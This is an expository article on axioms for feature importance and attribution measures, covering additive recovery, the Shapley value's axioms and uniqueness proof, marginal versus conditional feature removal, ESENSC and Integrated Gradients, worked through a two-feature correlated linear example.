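# Axioms for feature importance measures: additive recovery, agreement with linear coefficients, and which measures satisfy them

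## Feature importance and four meanings of "additive"

A feature importance score is a number that expresses how much one input of a statistical or machine-learning model (a "feature", such as age or income) matters to the model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) lists clinical trials and cancer diagnosis among the areas where researchers rely on such scores. Dozens of methods produce these scores, and they disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

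Part of the literature addresses this with axioms, which are conditions set in advance that an acceptable score must meet. One of the most natural, additive recovery, applies to models that add up a separate contribution from each feature. It requires each feature's score to reflect only that feature's own contribution. A surprising number of popular methods violate it.

### Models, data and a running example

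A model $f$ takes a list of feature values $x = (x_1, \dots, x_p)$ and returns a prediction $f(x)$. The regression function $\mu(x) = E[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average outcome $Y$ among all cases with those feature values. For example, it could be the average sale price of all houses with a given floor area in a given district. A fitted model estimates $\mu$, sometimes poorly.

Feature importance is hard to measure mainly because features can be correlated and can interact. Floor area and number of rooms are correlated because larger houses tend to have more rooms. Floor area and district interact if an extra square metre adds more to the price in an expensive district than in a cheap one. Either can occur without the other, since correlation is a property of the data and interaction is a property of the function. A function without interactions is additive, meaning that it is a constant plus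 a sum of functions of one feature each. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) treats interactions as what remains after removing the additive part. If the features are independent, the variances of these two parts add up to the variance of the function. For example, if $f(x) = x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ and the features are independent standard normals, the variance of $f$ is 3, and the product accounts for a third of it.

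Two correlated features are enough to show most of what can go wrong. Let

$$Y = 2X_1 + X_2 + \varepsilon,$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal (mean 0, variance 1) with correlation 0.6, and $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero, independent of both. The regression function is $\mu(x) = 2x_1 + x_2$, which has no interactions at all. Its variance, the part of the variance of $Y$ that the features explain, is

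$$4 + 1 + 2 \cdot 2 \cdot 1 \cdot 0.6 = 7.4.$$

When $X_1 = x_1$, the average of $X_2$ is $0.6x_1$, so the best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $2.6x_1$, with variance $2.6^2 = 6.76$. The best prediction from $X_2$ alone is $2.2x_2$, with variance $4.84$. The two variances add up to 11.6, more than the 7.4 to be explained, because much of the information $X_1$ provides about $Y$ is also available from $X_2$.

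In a variant of the example, $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, with the same two features. The regression function does not use $X_2$, but $X_2$ still predicts the outcome because $0.6x_2$ is a decent guess at $x_1$. On its own, $X_2$ explains 0.36 of the 1 unit of explained variance. A feature that the function does not use, but that is correlated with one it does use, is a proxy feature. One way the measures differ is in whether they give a proxy feature a score of zero.

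### What a score is about

An attribution gives each feature one number for a single prediction, which helps explain, for example, why a model priced a particular house so high. An importance measure gives each feature one number for the whole population or model, such as how much floor area matters to house prices. The literature calls attributions local and importance measures global.

It also matters whether the score describes a fitted model or the data. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) distinguish the importance of age in the regression function $\mu$ from its effect on the output of a particular estimator $\hat\mu$. They also distinguish both from the causal question of how the outcome would have changed if Mary had been five years younger. In *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) similarly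 distinguish the predictive power that a given model derives from a set of features from the power that the best possible model could derive. With squared error loss, the latter is the explained variance, which in the running example is 6.76 for $X_1$, 4.84 for $X_2$ and 7.4 for both.

A feature can have no importance to a model and still be important in the data. Suppose an analyst fits a model to the running example, and the fitting procedure drops $X_2$ and returns $2.6x_1$. This model doesn't use $X_2$, but $X_2$ is still important in the data because a model that also used it would predict better.

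### Removing a feature

Most methods measure a feature's contribution by how the model's behaviour changes when the feature is removed. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 existing methods in terms of three choices. These are how to remove features, which model behaviour to measure (a single prediction, or the loss over a dataset) and how to summarise the results as one number per feature.

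Most models cannot run with an input missing, so removing a feature requires substituting something for it. In the table below, $S$ is the set of features kept, $\bar S$ is the set removed, and $f$ is assumed to be the regression function. The last two columns give the prediction after removal.

| Removal | Prediction from the features that stay | Running example: $x_1 = 1$, $X_2$ removed | Proxy variant: $x_2 = 1$, $X_1$ removed |
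|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline $r$ (here 0) | $f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$ | 2 | 0 |
| Marginal | $E[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$ | 2 | 0 |
| Conditional | $E[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$ | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Refitting | $f_S(x_S)$, a new model trained on $S$ only | 2.6 | 0.6 |

The crudest option replaces the feature with a fixed baseline value, as image methods often do when they paint a patch of pixels grey or black. Marginal removal draws replacement values from the feature's own distribution, ignoring the remaining features, and averages the predictions. Permutation importance draws these values by shuffling the feature's column in the data. Conditional removal instead draws values from the feature's distribution given the remaining features. Refitting trains a new model without the feature, as LOCO ("leave out covariates") does.

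Some of the agreement in the table is specific to this example. The baseline of 0 matches marginal removal because 0 is the mean of the features and the function is linear. For a model $f(x) = x_2^2$, removing $X_2$ with a baseline of 0 gives a prediction of 0, while marginal removal gives 1. Conditional removal matches refitting because $f$ is the true regression function. If the analyst had a bad model such as $3x_1$, conditional removal of $X_2$ would give 3 at $x_1 = 1$, while refitting would still give 2.6.

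The difference between marginal and conditional removal matters most. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent. When the features are dependent, marginal removal feeds the model combinations that hardly ever occur. At $x_1 = 2$ the running example has $X_2$ centred on 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.8, but a marginal draw will occasionally supply $x_2 = -2$, four standard deviations away. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, warns against trusting a flexible model such as a regression tree to extrapolate that far from its training data. Conditional removal stays close to the data but mixes up the effects of the features. In the proxy variant the function ignores $X_2$, yet after conditional removal of $X_1$ the prediction varies with $x_2$.

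Researchers have not agreed on which drawback is worse. Covert and colleagues argue that only conditional removal is consistent with the standard rules of probability, but marginal removal is more common in practice. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, applies the Shapley value (a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain) to a model's prediction. Its original definition used conditional removal, but Bilodeau and colleagues point out that the most common implementation uses marginal removal for convenience.

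### Four properties with one name

The word "additive" and its relatives turn up all over this literature, attached to four different things.

Additive recovery requires the score of feature $j$ in a model without interactions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, to depend only on $f_j$ and the distribution of $X_j$. An attribution may also depend on the value $x_j$. In the running example, the score of $X_1$ must not change if the second term changes from $x_2$ to $5x_2$, or if the correlation changes from 0.6 to 0. Apley introduced a version of this idea for plots, called "additive unbiasedness", and used the model $f(x) = x_1 + x_2^2$ as an example. A plot of the average prediction among cases with a given $x_1$ shows $x_1 + E[X_2^2 \mid X_1 = x_1]$, so the curve for $X_1$ includes the influence of $X_2$. Marginal removal of $X_2$ gives the right curve, $x_1$ plus a constant.

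The name "additive recovery" appears in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022), for the change in a prediction when one feature moves by a fixed step: every term that does not involve the feature cancels. It appears again in Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*. Bilodeau and colleagues, however, call the property "linear". They write it as

$$\Phi(f, \mu, x)_j = \Phi(f_j, \mu_j, x_j),$$

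where $\Phi$ is the attribution, $f$ is a sum of one-feature functions and $\mu$ stands for the distribution of the features (a different $\mu$ from the regression function). This is an unfortunate choice of word. The one-feature functions need not be linear, and most papers on Shapley values, Mayer and Wüthrich included, use "linearity" for something else, described below. Anyone who reads a theorem about "complete and linear" methods has to check which linearity it means.

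For models whose one-feature functions are linear, Verdinelli and Wasserman propose an axiom called linear agreement, which requires the score of feature $j$ to equal its squared coefficient, $\beta_j^2$. This is stronger than additive recovery, which only limits what the score may depend on.

Completeness is about the total. The scores have to add up to a stated quantity, which for attributions is usually the prediction minus the average prediction:

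$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - E[f(X)].$$

For a measure that divides explained variance, the total in the running example would be 7.4. Game theorists call this property efficiency, and Verdinelli and Wasserman criticise it as a requirement of "additivity", but it has little to do with additive recovery. A rule that splits the total equally among all features is complete by construction but fails additive recovery, because changing $f_2$ changes the score of $X_1$. The gradient satisfies additive recovery, because in an additive model $\partial f/\partial x_j$ is $f_j'(x_j)$, which doesn't depend on the other features. It isn't complete, because gradients don't generally sum to a meaningful total.

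Additivity over games compares scores across several problems. A game here is a function $v$ that assigns a value to every subset of features, for example the prediction that remains when only those features stay. The condition is that the scores for a sum of two games are the sums of the scores:

$$\phi_j(v + w) = \phi_j(v) + \phi_j(w).$$

This is one of the axioms behind the Shapley value, and most authors call it linearity. If a forecaster adds the outputs of two models, each feature's attribution in the combined model is the sum of its attributions in the two models.

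It is tempting to conclude that additive recovery comes for free: cut the model into its one-feature parts, score each part, add up. The equal split already shows that this can't be right, since it satisfies additivity over games as well. What goes wrong is visible in the running example. Write $v_1$ for the game of the part $2x_1$ and $v_2$ for the game of the part $x_2$. Additivity gives

$$\phi_1(v_1 + v_2) = \phi_1(v_1) + \phi_1(v_2),$$

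and additive recovery needs the last term to vanish. Under marginal removal, adding $X_1$ to a subset never changes the value of the part $x_2$, so any rule that gives idle features zero will do. Under conditional removal $X_1$ is no longer idle in the game about $x_2$: learning that $x_1 = 1$ moves the expected value of $X_2$ from 0 to 0.6. And when the game is about explained variance, the model cannot even be cut up this way. The parts $2X_1$ and $X_2$ have variances 4 and 1, while the whole has 7.4.

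The additive form of an explanation is the weakest of the four. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee define a class of explanations with the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z'_i,$$

where each $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent. This is a format. It puts no restriction on the model and, taken alone, hardly any on the numbers $\phi_i$. Covert and colleagues use the same format for whole populations. Their "additive importance measures" are scores whose sum over a subset approximates the predictive power of that subset, and the class takes in permutation importance, leaving features out one at a time, and testing each feature alone, which can give wildly different answers.

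The quality of such an approximation depends on the game, and an additive model does not guarantee an additive game. In the running example, the model is additive, but adding $X_2$ to the empty set raises the explained variance from 0 to 4.84, while adding it to $X_1$ raises it only from 6.76 to 7.4. An additive game would assign $X_2$ a single number, which cannot match both the increase of 4.84 and the increase of 0.64.

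### What an axiom is for

An importance score can't be checked against the truth in the way a weather forecast can be checked against the weather. Hama, Mase and Owen write, in a line that Verdinelli and Wasserman quote, that "there is no ground truth for variable importance". Checking whether the scores seem sensible doesn't help much either. Hancox-Li and Kumar (2021), in *Epistemic values in feature importance methods*, relay the standard reason: when an explanation looks wrong, the method may be at fault, or it may be faithfully describing a model that is itself wrong.

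Axioms substitute for the missing ground truth about feature importance. The designer of a method states how a score must behave in cases where people have firm opinions, such as a linear model or a feature that has no effect, and proves that the method meets this requirement. Sarpong and Commey stress that the result is a theorem about the method and holds for any dataset. This is an advantage over benchmarks, though theorems have conditions. Their example is that Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradient along a straight line from a baseline to the input, satisfies completeness. Bilodeau and colleagues note that the original statement of this result is false in general and needs extra assumptions about the smoothness of the model.

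The more serious objection is about where the axioms come from. Hancox-Li and Kumar complain that papers call a property "desirable" without saying to whom or for what. In one of two user studies they cite, SHAP did little to help data scientists spot obvious problems in their data; in the other, its explanations fitted human intuition well. The proofs still hold, but they cannot settle which axioms a measure should satisfy. In the proxy variant, for example, suppose $X_1$ is income and $X_2$ is a neighbourhood statistic correlated with it. An auditor who asks whether the lender's formula uses the neighbourhood needs a score of zero for $X_2$. The same score would badly mislead a lender who cannot get income data and wonders whether to buy the neighbourhood statistic.

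## The Shapley axioms and what their uniqueness theorem fixes

The best-known axioms for feature importance come from the problem of dividing money that several people earned together. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley listed a few conditions that a reasonable rule for dividing it should meet and proved that exactly one rule meets them all.

### Four axioms and one formula

A cooperative game is a function $v$ of the kind described above, defined on the subsets of a set of players $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. For a model, the players are the features. In the running example, taking explained variance as $v$ gives $v(\{1\}) = 6.76$, $v(\{2\}) = 4.84$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 7.4$.

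A rule $\phi$ turns each game into one number per player. Most machine-learning papers state the axioms like this:

- Efficiency, which is completeness with the value of the full set as the total: $\sum_j \phi_j(v) = v(N)$.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_j(v)$.
- Dummy: if $v(S \cup \{j\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_j(v) = 0$.
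- Additivity over games, as defined earlier.

Shapley's own list, which the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* reproduces, has three axioms, because one of them covers both efficiency and dummies. The only rule that satisfies them is

$$\phi_j(v) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is player $j$'s marginal contribution to $S$. Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, interprets the weight in front of it as the probability that exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $j$ if the players arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that a player adds on arrival.

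With two players there are only two orders. In the running example, $X_1$ adds 6.76 if it comes first and $7.4 - 4.84 = 2.56$ if it comes second, so its score is the average, 4.66. $X_2$ adds 4.84 if it comes first and 0.64 if it comes second, so its score is 2.74. The scores add up to 7.4 because the contributions in any one order add up to the value of the full set.

### Why no other rule fits

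The usual uniqueness proof breaks a game into simpler games whose scores the axioms fully determine. For a nonempty set $T$, the unanimity game $u_T$ assigns value 1 to any subset that contains all of $T$ and 0 to every other subset. As Airiau notes in *Cooperative Games Lecture 7*, players outside $T$ never change the value, and players in $T$ are interchangeable. In the game $c\,u_T$, where $c$ is any number, the dummy axiom gives players outside $T$ a score of zero, symmetry gives players in $T$ equal scores, and efficiency makes those scores add up to $c$, so each player in $T$ gets $c/|T|$.

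It remains to show that every game is a sum of such pieces. A game is a list of $2^n - 1$ numbers, one for each nonempty subset, and there are equally many unanimity games, so it is enough that they are linearly independent. Suppose some combination of them, with coefficients that are not all zero, gave the game that is zero everywhere. Take a smallest set $C$ with a nonzero coefficient and evaluate the combination at $C$. Only the games for subsets of $C$ contribute there, and all of those except $u_C$ have coefficient zero, so the coefficient of $u_C$ must be zero too, which is a contradiction. Hence $v = \sum_T c_T u_T$ with unique coefficients, and additivity gives

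$$\phi_j(v) = \sum_{T \ni j} \frac{c_T}{|T|}.$$

In the running example the coefficients are 6.76 for $X_1$, 4.84 for $X_2$, and $7.4 - 6.76 - 4.84 = -4.2$ for the pair. The pair's coefficient corrects for the overlap between the two features. Symmetry requires splitting it equally, even though the regression function's coefficient on $X_1$ is twice its coefficient on $X_2$. Subtracting 2.1 from each feature's own coefficient again leaves 4.66 for $X_1$ and 2.74 for $X_2$.

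*Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) derives the same rule without assuming additivity or the dummy axiom. It keeps efficiency and symmetry and adds strong monotonicity, which requires a player's score to be at least as large in game $v$ as in game $w$ whenever the player's marginal contribution to every subset is at least as large in $v$ as in $w$. A player's score can therefore depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. A dummy's marginal contributions are all zero, as they are in the game where every subset is worth zero. Efficiency and symmetry give every player zero in that game, so a dummy scores zero in any game. Additivity also follows from the three axioms.

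### From games to predictions

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* builds on Young's version. Lundberg and Lee mark each feature as present (1) or absent (0) and add a mapping $h_x$ that turns any such list of zeros and ones back into a model input. The model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, $f_x(S)$, is then a game with starting value $\phi_0 = f_x(\emptyset)$. They then require three properties.

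Local accuracy is another name for efficiency, which requires $\phi_0$ plus the scores of the features present to equal $f(x)$. Missingness gives a score of zero to any feature absent from the input, so it has no effect in a table with no gaps. It differs from the dummy axiom, which concerns features that are present but make no difference. Consistency is Young's strong monotonicity. If one model responds at least as strongly as another to the addition of feature $j$, whichever other features are present, then $j$ cannot have a lower score in the first model than in the second.

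Without symmetry, which Young had assumed, the three properties do not single out Shapley values, although Lundberg and Lee concluded that they do and that symmetry was redundant. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, a mathematics thesis at the University of Amsterdam, gives a counterexample with two features, where the output is 0 with neither, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. A rule that adds features in a fixed order and credits each with the change it makes gives one feature 1 and the other 2. These scores add up to the correct total, and consistency holds because each score is one of the feature's marginal contributions. But the two features play identical roles, and the Shapley value is 1.5 for each. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, had already made the same point with a product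 of three features, where a fixed order can give all the credit to whichever feature comes last.

Restoring symmetry easily repairs the theorem. Van Batenburg proves this version, with symmetry and consistency applied only to the features present. Van Batenburg also corrects the weights in the published formula, which in one example give scores that sum to 1 when the total is 2. These corrections don't change the correct Shapley formula, but without symmetry the three properties would also allow a rule whose scores depend on the order of the columns in a spreadsheet.

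Some shortcuts for computing SHAP lose the guarantee altogether. Deep SHAP applies the Shapley value layer by layer inside a neural network. Sundararajan and Najmi compare this to a program that computes $x_1x_2x_3$ by first multiplying $x_1$ and $x_2$. With all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, the layered method assigns the three features $1/4$, $1/4$ and $1/2$. Multiplying $x_2$ and $x_3$ first would give $1/2$, $1/4$ and $1/4$. Both programs compute the same function, and its Shapley value is $1/3$ for each feature.

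### Many games, many Shapley values

All of these theorems start from a given $v$. They single out one way of dividing the values of the subsets, but they don't determine what those values should be. Lundberg and Lee state their result for a given mapping $h_x$, but it is easy to remember "the unique solution" and forget that condition.

Here are four games that analysts might set up for the running example, with their Shapley values. For the predictions, the input is $x = (1, 1)$ and the model is the regression function.

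| Game | Value of a subset $S$ | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, marginal removal | change from the average prediction | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Prediction, conditional removal | change from the average prediction | 1.7 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Prediction loss, marginal removal | reduction in expected squared error | 5.2 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Explained variance | variance of the best prediction from $S$ | 4.66 | 2.74 | 7.4 |

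Every row satisfies all four axioms, yet $X_1$ is twice as important as $X_2$ in one row, about 1.3 times as important in another and 2.4 times in a third. Some of this disagreement is expected, because two of the games concern a single prediction and two concern the population. But the top two rows differ even though they explain the same prediction of the same model.

Sundararajan and Najmi's longer list includes versions that refit the model on every subset, versions that set missing features to a baseline value, and Integrated Gradients, which corresponds to an extension of the Shapley value to continuous quantities. In marginal removal, an analyst can draw the removed features together, as they occur in the data, or draw each one separately. For example, if $f = x_1x_2$ and the features are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, the average prediction is 0.5 when they are drawn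 together and 0.25 when they are drawn separately. The total to be explained at $x = (1,1)$ is the prediction there, 1, minus this average, so it is 0.5 with the first method and 0.75 with the second.

The uniqueness theorem rules out every other way of dividing a given game's payoff, so their view that this multiplicity makes the result "meaningless" is too strong. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer one software package over another when the two use different games.

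They remedy this by stating axioms about the model $f$ directly. They keep efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity, applied to the model instead of the game, and add two more. Affine scale invariance means that switching a feature from Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change the attributions. Demand monotonicity means that if the model never decreases in a feature, raising that feature's value never lowers its attribution. Up to technical conditions, the only method that satisfies all six axioms is Baseline Shapley, the Shapley value with missing features set to a baseline. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, the only such method is Integrated Gradients. Proportionality means that when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the feature values. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at $(5, 1)$, Integrated Gradients gives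 180 and 36, in the ratio 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46.

The two uniqueness theorems single out different methods, and both methods still need the user to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as useful flexibility. For example, an explanation for a rejected loan applicant can use a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no attribution and the attribution goes to things the applicant can change. They admit that there is often no obvious baseline.

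### What the axioms mean for features

The dummy axiom applies to $v$, not $f$, so it does not guarantee a zero for proxy features, which can change $v$ under conditional removal. In one of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples, the model is $y^2$, and the data contain the points $(x, y) = (1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ in equal parts, plus a very rare point $(5, 5)$. At the rare point, $x = 5$ implies $y = 5$. Under conditional removal, the two features therefore share equally the difference between the prediction of 25 and the average of 2.5, and $x$ gets 11.25 even though the model never uses it.

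They saw the same thing with a linear model of diabetes progression fitted to records of 442 patients. Seven of its ten features had a coefficient of zero, but conditional removal still gave them nonzero attributions. This is partly because they estimated the conditional averages from patients with exactly the same values. If no other patient shares any of a patient's values, this method gives all ten features identical scores. Better estimation would fix the identical scores, but a proxy feature would still receive some attribution.

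Symmetry can also hold for the game but fail for the function. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of $f = x + y$, with independent features that are each 1 or 2. The attributions at $(2, 2)$ are $1 - p$ and $1 - q$, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of a 2. They count this as a failure because the function treats the features alike, but a rare 2 moves the prediction further from its average than a common 2 does. Additive recovery explicitly allows a score to depend on the feature's own distribution, so the difference seems harmless. Correlated features raise a harder question. Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021), in *Shapley values for feature selection*, point out that symmetry requires roughly equal credit for two strongly correlated features, although one is redundant and somebody choosing features would want to drop it. This applies to games like explained variance, where near-copies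 add nearly the same value to any subset of the other features, but not to marginal removal, where near-copies with different coefficients contribute differently.

Additivity over games is most natural when the sum of two games means something. Narahari uses the example of a cricket match in which the toss matters, where a player's expected share before the toss should be the average of the shares after winning and after losing it. The counterpart for predictions is a forest of decision trees, whose output is the average of the trees' outputs. Sundararajan and Najmi report that conditional removal breaks this property too, but their example depends on which features count as players. They add the model $x$ to the model $y^2$ from above and score each part with only its own feature as a player. Then $y$ gets 22.5 from the two parts scored separately and 13.25 from their sum. If both features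 are players in every game, $y$ gets 11.25 from one part and 2 from the other, which adds up to 13.25.

Efficiency is the most criticised axiom. Verdinelli and Wasserman see no reason to expect importance to add up, especially with interactions. If a model works only when two features are both present, removing either one destroys the full value of 1, and it would be reasonable to call each of them fully important. Efficiency and symmetry allow each only one half. Sundararajan and Najmi defend efficiency as part of the question being asked, since somebody who wants to know where a prediction's distance from the baseline came from wants the whole distance accounted for. Without efficiency, much of the total can go unassigned. If each feature in the running example gets only what it adds last, the scores are 2.56 and 0.64, and 4.2 of the 7.4 units of explained variance are assigned to neither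 feature. That is a good reason to want efficiency when dividing a total, but not when measuring how much worse the model would be without a feature.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also object that most submodels predict badly, and it isn't clear why a feature's performance in them should matter. These submodels have plenty of influence because the Shapley weights give every subset size the same total weight. With ten features, half the weight goes to subsets with at most four of the other nine. They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. The 4.66 for $X_1$ is an amount of explained variance, but it averages two different comparisons, what $X_1$ explains alone and what it adds to $X_2$.

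Averaging over submodels can produce scores that mislead feature selection, as Fryer and colleagues show with two small games. In one, three passengers share a taxi to homes along one route. A ride is worth 3 if it goes only as far as passenger 1's home, 7 if it reaches passenger 2's, and 10 if it reaches passenger 3's. The Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6, which is a fair way to split the fare. If the passengers are features, though, these values are misleading for selection, because feature 3 alone achieves the full 10 and the other two add nothing to it.

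In their other game, feature 1 is worth nothing alone but brings any team it joins to the maximum of 10, while features 2 and 3 are each worth 7 alone and still 7 together. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4. Keeping the two highest-scoring features gives 7, but replacing either with feature 1 would give 10.

Efficiency is also a problem when $v$ includes a penalty for the number of features, as some selection criteria do. The full set may then be worth less than a smaller one, so the scores divide up the value of a model that nobody intends to use. Fryer and colleagues conclude that the axioms guarantee nothing about feature selection. They don't call Shapley values useless, but say that their relevance depends on the game used to compute them.

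### ESENSC: a different rule from different axioms

The formula also has a practical drawback, which is that it needs the value of all $2^n$ subsets. Hiraki, Kongo and colleagues (2026), in *ESENSC*, turn this into an axiom. Their rule uses only the empty set, the full set, the features one at a time, and the full set with one feature missing. For each feature it averages the contribution on arriving first and the contribution on arriving last:

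$$b_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{j\}) - v(\emptyset) + v(N) - v(N \setminus \{j\})\bigr].$$

These numbers needn't add up to the total. Let $A$ be the set of features for which at least one of the two contributions is nonzero. ESENSC gives zero to features outside $A$ and spreads the discrepancy evenly over the rest:

$$\phi_j = b_j + \frac{1}{|A|}\Bigl[v(N) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in A} b_i\Bigr] \quad \text{for } j \in A.$$

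In the taxi game, $b$ is 1.5, 3.5 and 6.5. These values add up to 1.5 too much, so the rule subtracts 0.5 from each passenger's value, giving 1, 3 and 6, the same as the Shapley value. The two rules agree whenever the game has no interactions among three or more features. With three players, they also agree if all three are in $A$.

Hiraki and colleagues prove that, except when $n = 3$, ESENSC is the only rule that satisfies the following five axioms. The first two are the familiar efficiency and dummy axioms. The third, pairwise interaction splitting, requires that in games with at most pairwise interactions, each pair's joint effect is split equally between its two features. The fourth, restricted differential marginality, says that if two games have the same set $A$, and the contributions of two features in $A$ differ by the same amounts in both games, then the features' scores must also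 differ by the same amount in both. SHAP satisfies all four. The fifth, information parsimony, allows the scores to depend on the values of at most $2n + 2$ subsets, and SHAP violates it when there are four or more features. With 20 features, the limit is 42 subsets, whereas exact SHAP uses 1,048,576.

The limit is well chosen in one respect, because for $n \ge 3$ the other four axioms already require $2n + 2$ subsets to matter, so no smaller limit would work. But its purpose is to save computing time, and the time needed to compute the value of a middle-sized subset has no bearing on how important a feature is.

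ESENSC stayed close to exact SHAP in both the size and the ranking of attributions when tested on California house prices with a neural network and a boosted-tree model (XGBoost). It deviated less than many standard SHAP approximations, including Kernel SHAP, which was far off for the neural network. On a credit-risk dataset with 6 to 16 features, its rank correlation with exact SHAP was close to 1. Computing time grew roughly linearly up to 512 features, but accuracy could be checked only up to 16 because exact SHAP was infeasible beyond that. In the housing data, every feature beyond the original eight was random noise, so it remains unclear how ESENSC performs when many features interact.

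ESENSC's known failures come from the subsets it skips. A feature gets zero if it changes the value only when added to some, but not all, of the other features. Scores can jump when a feature enters or leaves $A$. Hiraki and colleagues also construct a four-feature game in which adding a feature never lowers the value of any subset, yet ESENSC gives one feature $-0.05$. The Shapley value can't be negative in such a game, because it averages contributions that are never negative.

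## Additive recovery for attributions of a single prediction

The Shapley axioms apply to a game that has already been chosen, and many games can be defined for the same prediction. Additive recovery is stated in terms of the model, so it can rule out some of those games.

### The property and its complete form

For attributions, additive recovery requires that in every additive model $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, the score of feature $j$ depends only on $f_j$, the distribution of $X_j$ and the value $x_j$.

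On its own this is a weak requirement. The slope of $f_j$ meets it, and so does a rule that gives every feature zero. Completeness removes nearly all of the freedom. Set every function except $f_j$ to zero, so that the whole total, $f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)]$, comes from feature $j$. If features that the model ignores score zero, feature $j$ gets all of it. Now put the other functions back. Under additive recovery the score of $j$ cannot change, so in the full model

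$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)].$$

Without the condition on ignored features, a rule could add 1 to the first feature's score and subtract 1 from the second's, whatever the model, and still have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues, who use the two properties as premises for a theorem about how little attributions reveal, rule this out in their definition. They require the score of $j$ to equal its score in a model whose only input is $j$, and completeness determines that score.

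Subtracting the average also makes the attributions independent of how constants are divided between $f_1$ and $f_2$. Moving a constant from one function to the other doesn't change the model or the difference between each function and its average. In the running example at $x = (1, 1)$, the complete form gives 2 to $X_1$ and 1 to $X_2$.

### Marginal removal

Under marginal removal, a subset $S$ of an additive model's features has the value

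$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i \notin S} E[f_i(X_i)].$$

Adding feature $j$ replaces $E[f_j(X_j)]$ with $f_j(x_j)$ and leaves every other term alone. Therefore

$$v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S) = f_j(x_j) - E[f_j(X_j)]$$

for every $S$ that doesn't contain $j$. The Shapley value averages these changes, and since they are all the same number, the average is that number too. The proof doesn't assume independent features, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages however the features are correlated.

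The proof also doesn't depend on the Shapley weights. Any weights that add up to 1 give the same result, including putting all the weight on the empty set (testing each feature alone) or on the full set (removing one feature at a time). So additive recovery does not single out the Shapley value. Requiring completeness as well doesn't single it out either, because ESENSC has both properties under marginal removal. In an additive model, its two contributions for each feature are equal and already sum to the total, so there is no discrepancy to spread. These rules differ only when the model has interactions.

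### The gradient and Integrated Gradients

The gradient of an additive model recovers the slope of each $f_j$, not its contribution to the prediction. In the running example, the gradient is $(2, 1)$ at every input, including $(0, 0)$, where the prediction equals the average and there is nothing to divide among the features, and $(3, -1)$, where the complete scores are 6 and $-1$.

For a linear model, multiplying the slope by the distance from a baseline $r$ fixes this. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) calls the result, $\beta_j(x_j - r_j)$, the canonical attribution for linear models. This multiplication doesn't work when $f_j$ is curved. If $f_j(x_j) = x_j^2$ and the baseline is 0, then at $x_j = 3$ the slope is 6 and the product is 18, but the feature has raised the prediction by only 9.

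Integrated Gradients replaces the slope at the input with the average slope on the way there. At each point on the straight line from $r$ to $x$, the partial derivative of an additive model is just the slope of $f_j$ at that point, so the attribution is

$$(x_j - r_j)\int_0^1 f_j'\bigl(r_j + \alpha(x_j - r_j)\bigr)\,d\alpha = f_j(x_j) - f_j(r_j).$$

The equality follows from substituting $u = r_j + \alpha(x_j - r_j)$. For the square, the average slope between 0 and 3 is 3, and multiplying it by the distance, also 3, gives the correct value of 9.

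With one baseline, the attribution is the difference between $f_j(x_j)$ and $f_j(r_j)$. Bilodeau and colleagues average over baselines drawn from the data, which replaces $f_j(r_j)$ with $E[f_j(X_j)]$, so the result equals marginal Shapley. Integrated Gradients and Baseline Shapley always agree on an additive model when they use the same baseline, although they gave different attributions on $(x_1 + x_2)^3$.

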